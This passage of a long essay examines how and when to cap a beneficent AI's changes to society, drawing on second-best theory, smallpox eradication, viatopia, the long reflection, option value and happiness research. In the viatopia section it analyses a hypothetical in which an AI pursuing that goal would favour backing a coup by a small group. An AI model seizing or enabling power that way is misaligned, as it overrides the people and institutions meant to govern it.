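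A better step cap would measure the total change since some starting date as well as the size of the latest step. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking several measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. The ministry could decide in advance that doctors must always make at least 60% of decisions, and stop after the ninth transfer, when their share would be 63%. The ministry would forgo any improvements the AI could have made in the remaining decisions, but it could still change its mind.

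### Stuck on a local peak

People who make only small improvements may reach a point where every small change makes things worse, even though a large change would make them much better. In the same way, a climber who only walks uphill can get stuck on top of a foothill.

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 how this can happen. Under their theory of the second best, if one of the conditions for an ideal economy cannot be met, meeting the others may no longer be desirable. As Lipsey recalls, Lancaster had already noticed that this left no justification for introducing ideal policies piecemeal.

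Suppose each unit of a monopoly's product costs $20 to make and causes $50 of pollution damage. The buyer who wants it most would pay about $100 for a unit, the next buyer a dollar less, and so on. The government can open the market to competition, charge a pollution tax of $50 a unit, or do both. The table shows the value to buyers minus the costs of production and pollution.

| Policy | Units sold | Net benefit |
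|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax | 40 | $400 |
| Competition, no tax | 80 | −$800 |
| Monopoly with tax | 15 | $337.50 |
| Competition with tax | 30 | $450 |

Suppose a polluting monopoly already produces close to the best amount. Introducing competition alone would lower the price and lead to far more pollution, while taxing the pollution alone would make the monopoly produce too little. Making both changes together would help, but an AI that could make only one change at a time, and only if it was an improvement, would never make either.

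Gerald Gaus explored the same problem for whole societies in *The Tyranny of the Ideal*. In a reply to commentators on the book, Gaus (2018) imagines a society that scores 50 for justice and whose ideal, a kind of democratic socialism, would score 100. Letting voters instead of officials decide on public goods such as roads would bring the society closer to the ideal. But while incomes remain unequal, the rich might control the votes, and justice could fall to 40. Putting officials in charge of incomes might raise justice to 60 but would move the society further from the ideal.

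If pursuing the ideal leads either to 100 or to getting stuck at 40, its expected value is higher than a sure 60 only if the chance of success is above one in three. Gaus doubts that people can know nearly enough to make that bet. With four areas of policy and three ways of running each, there are 81 possible societies, and with ten areas there are 59,049, most of them quite unlike any that people have lived in. He also thinks that people who got close to their ideal would almost certainly revise it. His example shows what small steps can miss, but he uses it mainly to warn against giving up sure improvements for a distant ideal.

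Alexander thinks Popper overlooked a middle course, which is to change several linked policies at once without rebuilding everything. His examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and Clement Attlee's postwar reforms in Britain. A government that introduced competition and the pollution tax together would be doing the same on a small scale. *Rugged landscapes*, a simulation of how health services improve, gives this some support. Small tests of change worked well on their own when the parts of a service had little effect on one another. As the parts became more interdependent, combining small tests with complete, already proven treatments or programmes worked best.

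A cap on how much an AI may change at once should allow it to propose linked changes as a package, provided somebody can test the package in one place and undo it.

### Smallpox and the Tanzanian villages

Some critics of caps would say that the greatest goods need large, permanent action, and the eradication of smallpox is their best example. When the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, smallpox was infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year and killing about 2 million. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Eradication allowed countries to stop vaccinating. Cutting cases by 99% would have saved nearly as many lives at first, but countries would have had to keep vaccinating indefinitely.

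A step cap that limited policies but not their benefits would still have allowed the smallpox campaign, because any country could have stopped vaccinating at any time. The campaign also relied heavily on small-scale experience. Doctors had been using smallpox vaccine since 1796. When vaccine ran short in eastern Nigeria in 1966, health workers tried vaccinating only the people around each outbreak. It worked, and the method became central to the campaign elsewhere. Eradication did create one lasting dependence, though few people would think it a reason to bring smallpox back. Most people alive today have no immunity and rely on the virus never escaping from the two laboratories that officially keep it.

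In Tanzania, a government that also wanted to improve people's lives had much less success. Lal (2014), in *Self reliance and the state*, says the ruling party began in 1967 by asking rural people to form communal villages. In 1973 it made resettlement compulsory. Summarist's *Compulsory Villagization in Tanzania*, a summary of a chapter in James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), reports that the campaign aimed to move at least 5 million people, about a third of the population, by 1976. The main motive was welfare, because the government could more easily provide schools and clinics to people who lived close together. Lal says the policy had unravelled by the late 1970s.

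The resettlement changed where people lived, how they farmed and who governed them, all at the same time. In Scott's account, planners often put villages near roads and far from good fields, with little regard for what farmers knew about their land. Severe droughts in several regions between 1974 and 1976 contributed to a major food shortage, so it was hard to tell how much of the damage was due to the policy. Officials sometimes destroyed old houses to stop people from returning. The effects may also have outlasted the policy, since children in the new villages received political education. *State-Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2022) studies the policy's long-term impact almost 50 years later.

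The villages began as a voluntary experiment, which Popper might have approved of. But people's reluctance to move was evidence that the plan didn't suit them, and the government responded by forcing them to go.

These two cases can't show how often large plans succeed, because people remember smallpox for its success and the Tanzanian villages for their failure. The World Health Organization also tried to eradicate malaria, starting in 1955, and gave up in 1969. Still, the comparison suggests which large plans are worth considering. The smallpox campaign had three advantages that the Tanzanian plan lacked: a single aim that almost everyone shared, a tested method, and results within weeks.

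### People who can't wait

Nobody can compensate people who die waiting for an improvement. Suppose an AI could safely make life 2.7 times better today, but a rate cap spreads the improvement over a century at 1% a year. The table shows what people of different ages would gain, measured in years of life at today's level.

| Years left to live | Gain at 1% a year | Gain from the immediate improvement |
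|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 17 |
| 30 | 5.1 | 51 |
| 60 | 22.5 | 102 |

Under the cap, a person with 60 years left to live gets 22% of the possible gain, but a person with ten years left gets only 3%. Popper held that nobody should treat one generation's misery as a mere means to the lasting happiness of later ones. He was criticising utopian planners, but an old or sick person could make the same objection to a rate cap meant to protect people in the future.

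Popper's own method doesn't have to be slow, however. He recommended it partly because governments could use it without waiting for a perfect plan, and he thought anyone who is suffering has a claim to all possible help. An AI could also take many small steps at the same time. Five separate improvements of 1% a year would together make life 145 times better in a century. The ministry could try each one in a different district first, so that it could tell which improvement had which effect.

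A successful treatment can spread quickly too. If the ministry doubles the number of districts after each good result, a treatment that starts in one district reaches all 100 after seven doublings. For an acute infection, doctors can see within weeks whether a treatment works, so this might take a few months. For a treatment that slows ageing, each round of results could take years, and many people who are old today would die before it reached their district. The ministry could let them try the treatment early if they understood the risk. Nobody else would be in danger if it failed, and the results would help the ministry decide sooner about everyone else.

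## The case for a temporary cap

A ministry can test improvements one at a time to find out which work, but some decisions, such as how countries divide up the planets of other stars, can't be tried on a small scale first and redone if they go badly. Some people therefore want a beneficent AI's most ambitious work to wait, without claiming that life is already good enough. They would lift the cap once people know more about what is safe and what is worth having.

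### Viatopia

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) proposes that we aim in the meantime for a viatopia (from words meaning "by way of this place"), a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. He thinks humanity can work out what would put it in a good position without knowing where it wants to end up. A teenager with no idea what career to choose can still see that a good education will help, and lost hikers know to climb to where they can see the land.

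He contrasts this with utopianism, which means working out the ideal society and trying to build it directly. Since Plato's *Republic*, writers have described many supposedly perfect societies that look dreadful to later readers, and he expects that any we designed would too.

He has more sympathy for protopia, which he equates with Popper's piecemeal engineering. But he objects that superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and people would need some way to rank them. For example, they would have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to become wiser and safer first. A rule of fixing the most urgent problem gives no clear answer, and may favour quick gains over humanity's long-term prospects.

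To say what a viatopia would contain, MacAskill borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's provisional list of *societal* primary goods is:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological ability
- the ability to avoid war and other competition that leaves everyone worse off
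- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

He adds some conditions that would help a society steer. The society should keep many different futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and let better arguments win over time. It should also make decisions in ways that help people achieve what they value, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. An AI capped along these lines could work at full speed on vaccines and crop yields, and would hold back only from changes that closed off other futures.

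In the forum discussion of the essay, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing an ideal society should be better at describing a viatopia. This objection seems too pessimistic about the first list, since people who disagree about the ideal society can still agree that they don't want a war. The objection is stronger against the steering conditions. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they would also disagree about whether the better ones were winning.

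MacAskill's exact definition of a viatopia would raise a different problem if it became an AI's goal. A society qualifies if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), which defends markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future, tests this definition with a hypothetical coup. Suppose a small group with good morals could seize power and would have a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the best feasible outcome, while keeping democracy would certainly lead to one worth 45%. The coup is worth only 10% in expectation, but it offers the only chance of reaching a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which option a viatopian should choose. MacAskill could choose democracy, because his definition describes a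 good position to be in and doesn't tell people to maximise their chance of reaching it. But an AI given the goal of reaching a viatopia would have a reason to choose the coup.

### Where viatopia and protopia differ

A commenter called Simon asked for examples of actions that a viatopian and a protopian would disagree about, since people pursuing protopia would probably want the same primary goods. The two agree about most things. For example, both would want the ministry's AI to treat malaria and to avoid starting a pandemic.

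Protopians and viatopians are more likely to disagree when an improvement now reduces people's choices later. In the earlier example, the ministry handed its AI 5% of the remaining medical decisions each year, and the fourteenth transfer left too few doctors to train replacements. A protopian who asks only whether patients will be better off next year would approve that transfer, while a viatopian would refuse it. But Kelly counts extra choices as part of progress, so a careful protopian might refuse it too.

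The difference is clearer when nobody is suffering yet. Popper's engineer looks for the most urgent evils, and the ownership of distant star systems isn't one of them. But if whoever arrives first can keep those systems indefinitely, a viatopian would want countries to agree on rules before anyone sets out.

### The long reflection

MacAskill and Ord had earlier proposed a *long reflection*, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible on a large scale. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's descriptions from 2018. In one interview, he imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. In another, he suggested the reflection might take a million years.

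These lengths are short compared with how long humanity might last. If people survive for a billion years, 10,000 years is the same fraction of their future as seven hours is of an 80-year life. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord proposes three stages, in which humanity first reduces the risk of catastrophe to a very low level, then reflects, and only then tries to achieve its full potential.

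The main reason to reflect for so long is that intelligent people have often been confident in terrible moral views. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that people who had settled space a few centuries ago might have taken slavery with them, and that we have no good reason to think we are the first generation without a comparable blind spot.

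Plausible moral theories can disagree about whether a future is good. Suppose an AI could create a trillion people, each with a lifetime welfare of 1, where 0 is a life barely worth living. Someone who adds up welfare would count this as a gain of 1 trillion. Someone who thinks a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above 2 would subtract 2 from each life and count a loss of 1 trillion. If the AI acts on the wrong theory, it could do enormous harm that looks like a benefit.

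The long reflection need not stop an AI from helping people in the meantime. MacAskill hoped that humanity would deal with poverty and other severe problems before the reflection began. During it, AI systems would offer arguments and perhaps new kinds of experience, while people kept the final judgement or handed it over very gradually. He thought it would be "quite a reckless thing" to tell a clever AI to work out what is right and then do it. In the terms used earlier, he wanted a temporary step cap on decisions of cosmic importance and a mandate cap on moral ones. He now regards the long reflection as only one possible form of viatopia, and thinks it might not take long.

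### What waiting is worth

Economists have a more general theory of when waiting is worthwhile. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop or preserve land. Developers who leave a wild valley alone can still build on it later, but nobody can restore it once they have built. If people will later find out how much the valley is worth in its natural state, preserving it has extra value because they can still act on what they learn. Claude Henry reached a similar result independently in the same year.

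The OECD calls this extra value *quasi-option value* and lists its conditions as uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn. Fear of risk isn't one of them, so even someone who cares only about expected values should be willing to wait.

The ministry's choice meets all three conditions if it can find out whether its ambitious plan is safe. At a 5% risk of failure, going ahead at once is worth 95 − 50 = 45 thousand life-years, as before.

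Suppose the ministry instead carries out the modest plan first, which adds 10 thousand life-years, and spends five years finding out whether the ambitious plan would work. If it would, the ministry goes ahead, though the gain has shrunk from 100 to 80 thousand. If it wouldn't, the ministry abandons the plan. Waiting is then worth

10 + 0.95 × 80 = 86 thousand life-years,

almost twice as much as acting at once. Now suppose the ministry waits but learns nothing, and goes ahead anyway. That is worth 10 + 76 − 50 = 36 thousand, which is less than acting at once. The whole difference between 36 and 86 comes from avoiding the 5% chance of losing a million life-years.

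The advantage of waiting also depends on how bad a failure would be. If the ministry could undo a failure before it did any harm, acting at once would be worth 95 thousand life-years, which is more than waiting would be worth. Waiting is better only if a failure would cause the loss of more than 180 thousand life-years.

The calculation helps answer Simon's question about protopia. Suppose the ministry can afford either to shorten waiting lists, which would add 3,000 life-years this year, or to test the ambitious plan, which would add none this year. A protopian looking for the biggest improvement this year would shorten the waiting lists. But without the test, the ministry can expect at most 48,000 life-years in total, compared with 86,000 if it pays for the test.

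### Learning by trying

People don't always learn more by waiting. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn about the consequences of development whether or not they went ahead with it. That may be true of some risks. For example, other countries might try the ministry's plan first. But if the only way to discover a treatment's side effects is to give it to people, banning the treatment would prevent anyone from discovering them.

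A small trial often solves this problem. Suppose the country has 100 similar districts, and the ministry tries the ambitious plan in one while the other 99 follow the modest plan. If gains and losses are proportional to the number of districts, waiting is worth about 85.6 thousand life-years, almost as much as if the ministry could get the same information without a trial. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, likewise found that some conclusions of the original theory need changing when people can develop part of the land instead of all or none of it. A cap that allows trials is therefore usually much better than one that forbids the ambitious plan. The exception is a plan whose failure would spread beyond the trial, such as releasing an engineered virus.

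Tests are also fallible. If a test would catch only some dangerous plans, the ministry gains less from waiting and has less reason to accept a cap that might never end. The table assumes that the ministry carries out any plan that passes the test, if somebody lifts the cap.

| Share of dangerous plans caught | Value of waiting (thousands of life-years) | Highest acceptable chance that nobody lifts the cap |
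|---|---|---|
| All | 86 | 54% |
| Half | 61 | 31% |
| A quarter | 48.5 | 9% |
| None | 36 | Waiting is always worse |

A test has to catch only about 18% of dangerous plans for waiting to be as good as acting at once. The 54% in the first row is the highest chance of the cap never being lifted at which waiting is still as good as acting at once. It comes from solving 10 + (1 − *q*) × 76 = 45, where *q* is that chance. This limit is surprisingly high, and it holds only when the test is perfect and the possible loss is very large. In the earlier example of permanent stagnation, where waiting removed only five percentage points of extinction risk, the limit was 5.9%.

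It is harder to say how much a long reflection would teach anyone about values. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans need a long and uncertain process of correcting their flaws before they are ready for very powerful technology, and that a lack of time to think isn't their main problem. A commenter on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* worried that good habits of reasoning spread partly because societies without them risked conquest. People protected from all competition might therefore reason worse.

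A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* added that long chains of reasoning go wrong if people never check them against experience. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of being right, and mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%. The commenter preferred that people reflect while expanding into space. This would give them more experience to learn from, but it would also let them make the irreversible mistakes that the reflection was meant to prevent.

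### What AI can speed up

If AI does most of the thinking, a reflection that would take humans thousands of years might take only months. In Forethought's *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), Stefan Torges argues that this claim conflates two processes, "learning" and "becoming".

Learning means acquiring more accurate factual beliefs. AI can greatly speed this up by producing evidence and arguments in parallel. People would take longer to understand the results, but they could defer to an AI that had repeatedly been right, as they already defer to doctors and engineers.

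Becoming means changing what you value and how you make decisions. Suppose an AI runs millions of simulations of you and reports that after enough reflection you would want to fill the universe with a particular crystal. You still wouldn't care about the crystal, because you haven't had the experiences that changed the simulated versions of you. Different ways of reflecting might also lead to different results, and you would have to choose which to trust.

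It wouldn't help for the AI to predict your decision. Either you would have made the same choice without hearing the prediction, or hearing it would cause your choice, and the AI would in effect have chosen for you. You could hand over the decision entirely, but you would first have to choose between an AI that follows your present values, one that follows the values you would have after reflection, and one that follows moral truths you may dislike.

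Torges concludes that people can finish reflecting within months only by handing almost all of the reflection to AI. They would then be giving control of the future to versions of themselves that had reflected for thousands of years longer, and whose aims they might not understand. They would have to live in the resulting world with the values they have now.

The distinction may be less sharp than Torges suggests, because facts often change people's values. Some people stop eating meat after learning how farms treat animals, and an AI that explained such facts well could speed up these changes. But Torges does seem right that telling people what they will later think is a poor substitute for persuading them.

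By contrast, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that change their priorities in response to moral arguments, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. Goldstein and Salib ask what would happen if such an AI reached conclusions that most people reject. Society could be forced to obey it, which would be illiberal, or the AI could argue its case like anyone else and might well fail to persuade people.

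The distinction between learning and becoming suggests that the ministry needs different timetables for different caps. AI may help researchers find out sooner whether a treatment for ageing causes cancer, which is a matter of fact, although some side effects take decades to appear. But whether people want a society in which most of them live for 1,400 years depends partly on what they come to value, so a cap that lasts until they all agree might never be lifted.

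### How a temporary cap could become permanent

*'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), by the economist Robin Hanson, is the best-known attack on waiting. Hanson argues that within a few decades, many small choices add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much more control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and he thinks anything able to do it would deserve the name "world government". He also argues that people would get used to a static world and come to regard it as ideal. If ending the wait required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

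Economic growth makes the difficulty worse. Goldstein and Salib calculate that at 3% a year, an economy would become more than 360 times as large in 200 years. Such growth would itself bring radical changes, so a period of reflection meant to come before radical change would require stopping even ordinary growth.

Defenders of the long reflection replied to Hanson in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*. One noted that humans lived for many thousands of years with little technological change, so a static society is possible. That is true, but it also makes Hanson's fear of a permanently static society more plausible. Another said that people could allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only irreversible ones. The reply was that, with enough effort, perhaps everything except extinction can be reversed, in which case the rule would forbid almost nothing.

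A third participant doubted that people would put up with the restrictions, since it is hard to imagine a government paying for Alzheimer's research while forbidding anyone to live past 120 for the next thousand years. Some defenders accepted that a period of reflection might never end but still preferred that to extinction.

Hanson allows that people could perhaps delay a few kinds of change for a while, to think harder about especially important decisions. Most caps on a beneficent AI would be delays of this kind. If the ministry delays one treatment for five years, it doesn't need a world government to do so, and the rest of society can keep changing.

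EA Forum's *Long reflection* reports an objection from Felix Stocker and Hanson that people can't make themselves safe first and leave all the irreversible decisions for later. Removing nearly all risk of catastrophe would require lasting decisions about global government, space settlement and human enhancement, which are among the things people were supposed to reflect on first.

Enforcing a cap can also close off options. A ministry can cap its own AI without monitoring anyone else, but to cap every powerful AI in the world, governments would need inspectors and a way to punish cheating. An authority strong enough to stop all cheating might also be strong enough to refuse to disband. People who want to keep the future open therefore need to consider how much control a cap requires, as well as what it forbids.

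A cap also gives some people an interest in keeping it. Under the modest plan, clinics hire staff, suppliers sign contracts and an inspectorate checks that the AI stays within its limits. After five years, they may all have reason to ask for another study before the cap is lifted. Patients may also prefer what they know, like the Californian electricity customers who mostly chose to keep the service they had. The company selling the ambitious plan has the opposite incentive, and may describe every remaining doubt as settled.

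Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, raises a more basic doubt about leaving decisions to the future. If wise and careful people are in charge later, they will probably have avoided most of the bad outcomes already. The worst futures are more likely to come from accidents, or from people who don't reflect at all. The figure of 86 thousand life-years likewise depends on somebody reading the test results and acting on them. If a future minister would ignore them, waiting is worth no more than 36 thousand.

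### Who may lift the cap, and on what evidence

Hanson's worry about a veto depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose a council of ten experts decides once, after the five-year wait, whether to allow the ambitious plan. Each expert, judging independently, has a 90% chance of recognising a safe plan as safe and a 30% chance of mistaking a dangerous one for safe.

| Votes needed to lift the cap | Chance of approving a safe plan | Chance of approving a dangerous plan | Value of waiting (thousands of life-years) |
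|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.99% | 15% | 78.5 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 4.7% | 83.5 |
| 7 | 98.7% | 1.1% | 84.5 |
| 8 | 93% | 0.2% | 80.6 |
| 9 | 74% | 0.01% | 65.9 |
| 10 | 35% | Almost zero | 36.5 |

Seven votes is the best requirement here. If the council has to be unanimous, it will almost never approve a dangerous plan, but it will also reject a safe one about two times in three. The ministry would then do better to act at once despite the 5% risk, an option worth 45 thousand. Real experts often rely on the same studies and make the same mistakes, so the figures for approving dangerous plans are too low. The remedy is better evidence, such as a second trial run by different researchers, because one bad study can mislead even a unanimous council.

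The ministry should say beforehand what evidence would be enough to lift the cap. For a treatment, it might require a trial of a minimum size, with a death rate below a set limit after a given number of years. If officials set the standard only after seeing the results, opponents and supporters can each argue for one that gives the answer they want. Officials can also lift the cap in stages, first for volunteers, then for a few districts, and finally for everyone. Developers could introduce an AI's unrequested help in the same gradual way. Bostrom similarly advises pausing briefly once a superintelligent system exists, because people can learn more from testing the real system than from waiting for it.

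The cap's default also matters, because parliament may not decide. Suppose the evidence is good enough, but parliament has only a one-in-five chance of voting each year. A cap that lasts until parliament repeals it will continue for about five unnecessary years on average. If this reduces the gain from 80,000 to 60,000 life-years, waiting is worth 67,000 instead of 86,000. A cap that lapses on a fixed date avoids this delay, but an untested plan might take effect if parliament is deadlocked. The ministry could let the cap lapse automatically only for plans that have passed the agreed tests.

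No such test exists for a cap meant to last until people settle their values. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, also by MacAskill, suggests a series of short pauses. The country leading in AI might pause for a month, which it could do alone without losing its lead. If its leaders needed more time, they could extend the pause for another month, and later perhaps for longer. Similarly, representatives of every country might spend a month writing a temporary constitution for a world with advanced AI, which would last only a year. Neither group would have to guess at the start how much time it needed, and each would have better AI advice every time it decided.

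MacAskill warns that bad governments could extend their power in the same way. A world government that was secure for ten years might use that time to secure itself for another 20, then another 40. After five such periods, it would have ruled for 310 years without ever needing to plan for more than 160 at a time. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Short renewals therefore protect people only if those who benefit from the cap can't approve the next extension. If the ministry's inspectorate wants another year, it should have to persuade a parliament that includes representatives of the waiting patients.

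## How much better human lives could become

A permanent level cap could deprive people of an enormous amount of good or almost none, depending on how good a human life can get and how soon further improvements stop mattering.

A person's life could improve in three ways. It could last longer, each year could feel better, or the person could gain new capacities that allow experiences nobody can have now. Longer life and better experience multiply each other. If someone has 40 years left and we count each year as 1 unit, doubling either the number of years or their quality adds 40 units, but doubling both adds 120. Capping the person's remaining life at 40 years therefore forgoes twice as much good if the AI also doubles the quality of each year. New capacities are harder to count because they can add new kinds of experience, as learning to read does.

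### The same cap on three curves

Suppose the ministry's AI could raise living conditions to 1,000 times today's level, but a level cap stops it at ten times. How much people lose depends on how the value of a life grows as conditions improve. The table compares three possibilities, each scaled so that the improvement the cap allows is worth 10 points.

| How value grows | Gain under the cap | Gain lost | Share of the possible gain lost | Share lost if the cap is 100 times today's level |
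|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a straight line | 10 | 1,100 | 99% | 90% |
| Logarithmically | 10 | 20 | 67% | 33% |
| Up to a ceiling | 10 | 1.1 | 10% | 0.9% |

On the straight line, every unit of improvement adds the same value. On the logarithmic curve, every tenfold improvement adds 10 points. On the last curve, conditions *x* times as good as today's add 11.1 × (1 − 1/*x*) points, so the total gain can never exceed 11.1.

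The curve also affects how much risk is worth taking. Suppose life today is worth 50 points, so life under the cap is worth 60, and an attempt to go beyond the cap might kill the person. The attempt is worthwhile at a risk of death up to 95% if value grows in a straight line, but only up to 25% if it grows logarithmically and 1.8% if it approaches the ceiling. Planners who agree about everything the cap allows could therefore still disagree about whether to lift it.

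### How many years people want

Bostrom's paper on timing supposed that a successful launch would give people another 1,400 years. Most people give a much smaller number when pollsters ask how long they want to live. Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they’re 91* (2025) reports a survey of 8,750 US adults. Their average answer of 91 was 13 years above US life expectancy at birth, and only 29% wanted to reach 100.

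When asked how long they would like to live, people may give low answers because they picture the extra years as years of illness. To test this, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (*How much is enough in a perfect world?*, 2018) asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions this question twice, first supposing they aged normally and then supposing they had a magic pill that gave eternal youth. The median answer rose only from 90 to 120 years, although 29.3% said they would take the pill and live forever.

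These answers aren't very stable. In Peru, the median with the pill was 150 years in that study and 500 in the same researchers' second one. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, cites a survey in which only 27% of people wanted to live to 100 or beyond. Yet later in the same survey, 64% said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and a life without smoking, alcohol or stress. Bostrom suggests that the later question sounded more like a practical choice, whereas people may have answered the earlier one to show that they had come to terms with death. Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) fits this explanation. Most Americans said they would not want treatments that let them live to 120 or more, but about two-thirds thought most other people would.

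In a survey of 1,000 US adults for National Geographic, 64% said they would accept a shorter life if it spared them physical and mental decline (McKeever, 2026, *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*). But 61% said they would stop their biological age at a particular year if they could, which might let them live for a very long time.

Bostrom thinks people who have reached old age are the best judges of a long life. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than be paraplegic, yet most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. In the same way, a 20-year-old may say that 90 years is enough, but most healthy 90-year-olds want another year. He admits that an irrational fear of death could distort their judgement. Their wish to keep living is good evidence against capping lifespans at 90, but much weaker evidence about life at 500, an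 age nobody has reached.

Averages also hide how unevenly a cap on lifespan would affect people. Oxford Longevity Project's *The Global Longevity Survey* found that 37.4% of people wished to live forever and the same share did not. NIM's *Between Aspiration and Everyday Life*, a study of several countries, found that people in Japan wanted to live fewer years than they could expect to. Suppose that 70 people out of 100 want to live to 90 and the other 30 want to live to 1,000. A cap at 90 would take nothing from the 70, who would have no personal reason to object, but it would take a total of 27,300 years from the 30, an average of 273 years per person across all 100.

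### What income shows about happiness

Studies of income provide some of the best evidence on how happiness responds to better conditions. In 2010, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found that it keeps rising well beyond $200,000. Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why their results differed, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator.

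In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) reanalysed 1.7 million reports of happiness from 33,391 employed American adults. Participants had rated how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good" when prompted by phone, typically three times a day for several weeks. Each doubling of income was associated with about the same increase in average happiness.

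The exception was the unhappiest 15 to 20%, whose happiness rose with income up to $100,000 but then barely changed. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that their remaining misery may come from things money doesn't relieve, such as heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression. Among the happiest people, happiness rose even faster above $100,000. Kahneman and Deaton had missed this because they asked yes-or-no questions, to which most well-off people gave the happiest possible answers.

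The differences are small, though. Median happiness at household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 differed by about five points out of 100. If the logarithmic pattern continues, gaining another five points would take an income of about $4.2 million. Kahneman and Deaton found that a fourfold difference in income had less than a third of the effect of a headache. An AI that only made people richer might therefore soon be unable to make them feel much happier, while one that cured chronic pain or depression could do far more. Limiting psychiatric treatment could harm the unhappiest people far more than capping incomes at $100,000, which would have little effect on their happiness.

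Income seems to matter more when people judge their lives as a whole. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires* describes a later study in which Killingsworth compared ordinary earners with two groups of very rich people, including some of the 400 richest Americans. People on low incomes rated their satisfaction a little above 4 out of 7, and the rich groups rated theirs close to 6. The satisfaction gap between the rich and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners. A logarithmic curve predicts roughly this pattern, so the larger gap doesn't imply that satisfaction rises faster as income grows. If low and middle incomes are $15,000 and $75,000, a gap three times as large corresponds on a logarithmic curve to an income of about $9 million.

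Capra and Kniesner (2025), in *Daniel Kahneman’s Underappreciated Last Published Paper*, go further and argue that the 2023 results contradict the usual assumption that extra income is worth less to the rich than to the poor. Their argument seems right only for equal percentage increases. On the average curve, the happiness gained from an extra $10,000 a year never falls to zero, but it drops from about 0.9 points at an income of $15,000 to about 0.07 points at $250,000.

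Other recent studies support the general pattern. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (2025) analyzed survey data with two algorithms that could fit almost any curve, and both produced one close to logarithmic. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (2026) found that people's everyday emotions tended to improve as European countries grew richer. People partly adapt to better conditions, but *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* (2026) cites evidence that their usual level of happiness can change permanently. None of this proves that the money caused the happiness. Killingsworth and colleagues compared people at different incomes and did not follow the same people as they became richer.

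Even perfect data on present incomes would say little about much better lives. Suppose happiness, in points above that of someone earning $15,000, follows this curve, where *x* is income in thousands of dollars:

14.8 / (1 + √(61.2 / *x*)) − 4.9

Between $15,000 and $250,000, this curve stays within a twentieth of a point of the logarithmic curve, so researchers could not tell them apart with any realistic survey. If income then rose another thousandfold, the logarithmic curve would add 12 points, whereas this curve would add fewer than five no matter how high income rose.

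The answer scale also has a ceiling, so someone who already rates their feelings at 95 out of 100 can report an improvement of at most five points, even if their life becomes ten times as good. And these studies can measure only the effects of things money already buys, which don't include a cure for ageing or an emotion nobody has yet felt.

### A world that doesn't need effort

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would be left for people to do if technology solved every practical problem. Most earlier writers imagined what he regards as shallow utopias, where people still have problems but handle them better. In Scott Alexander's examples from Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the government shares scarce goods fairly and sick people get excellent free care. In a deep utopia, nobody's effort is needed for any practical purpose, and people can redesign their own bodies and minds.

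Losing paid work is the easier problem. Bostrom calls this "shallow redundancy" and thinks people could deal with it by developing a culture of leisure, with more time for art, sport, nature, food and conversation (Hammerton 2024, in a review titled *Deep Utopia* after the book). He also points out that nobody regards retirement or the end of child labour as a disaster (Bayesian Investor, *Book review*).

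In "deep redundancy", technology could also replace the work people do on themselves. Tiny robots might keep people fit while they slept, and AI might edit knowledge and skills directly into their brains, so nobody would need to exercise or study. People could still run or read for pleasure, but they could no longer justify it as necessary for getting fit or learning something.

Pleasure would survive most easily. Bostrom imagines technology that produces bliss directly and safely, in far more varied forms than any drug can. People who feel that this is cheating could instead spend their time appreciating art and scientific discoveries, perhaps with minds altered to notice much more in them. They could also enjoy things that never had a practical purpose, such as a walk or a cup of tea.

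People would still have games, because the rules exclude the easy way. Climbing a mountain is still worthwhile today even though a climber could hire a helicopter. People who want others to depend on them could have what Bostrom calls artificial purposes. For example, one person might arrange to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which would give the climber a real reason to go. Scott Alexander finds this a little gimmicky and suggests a more natural version, in which an athlete competes for a community that cares about the result.

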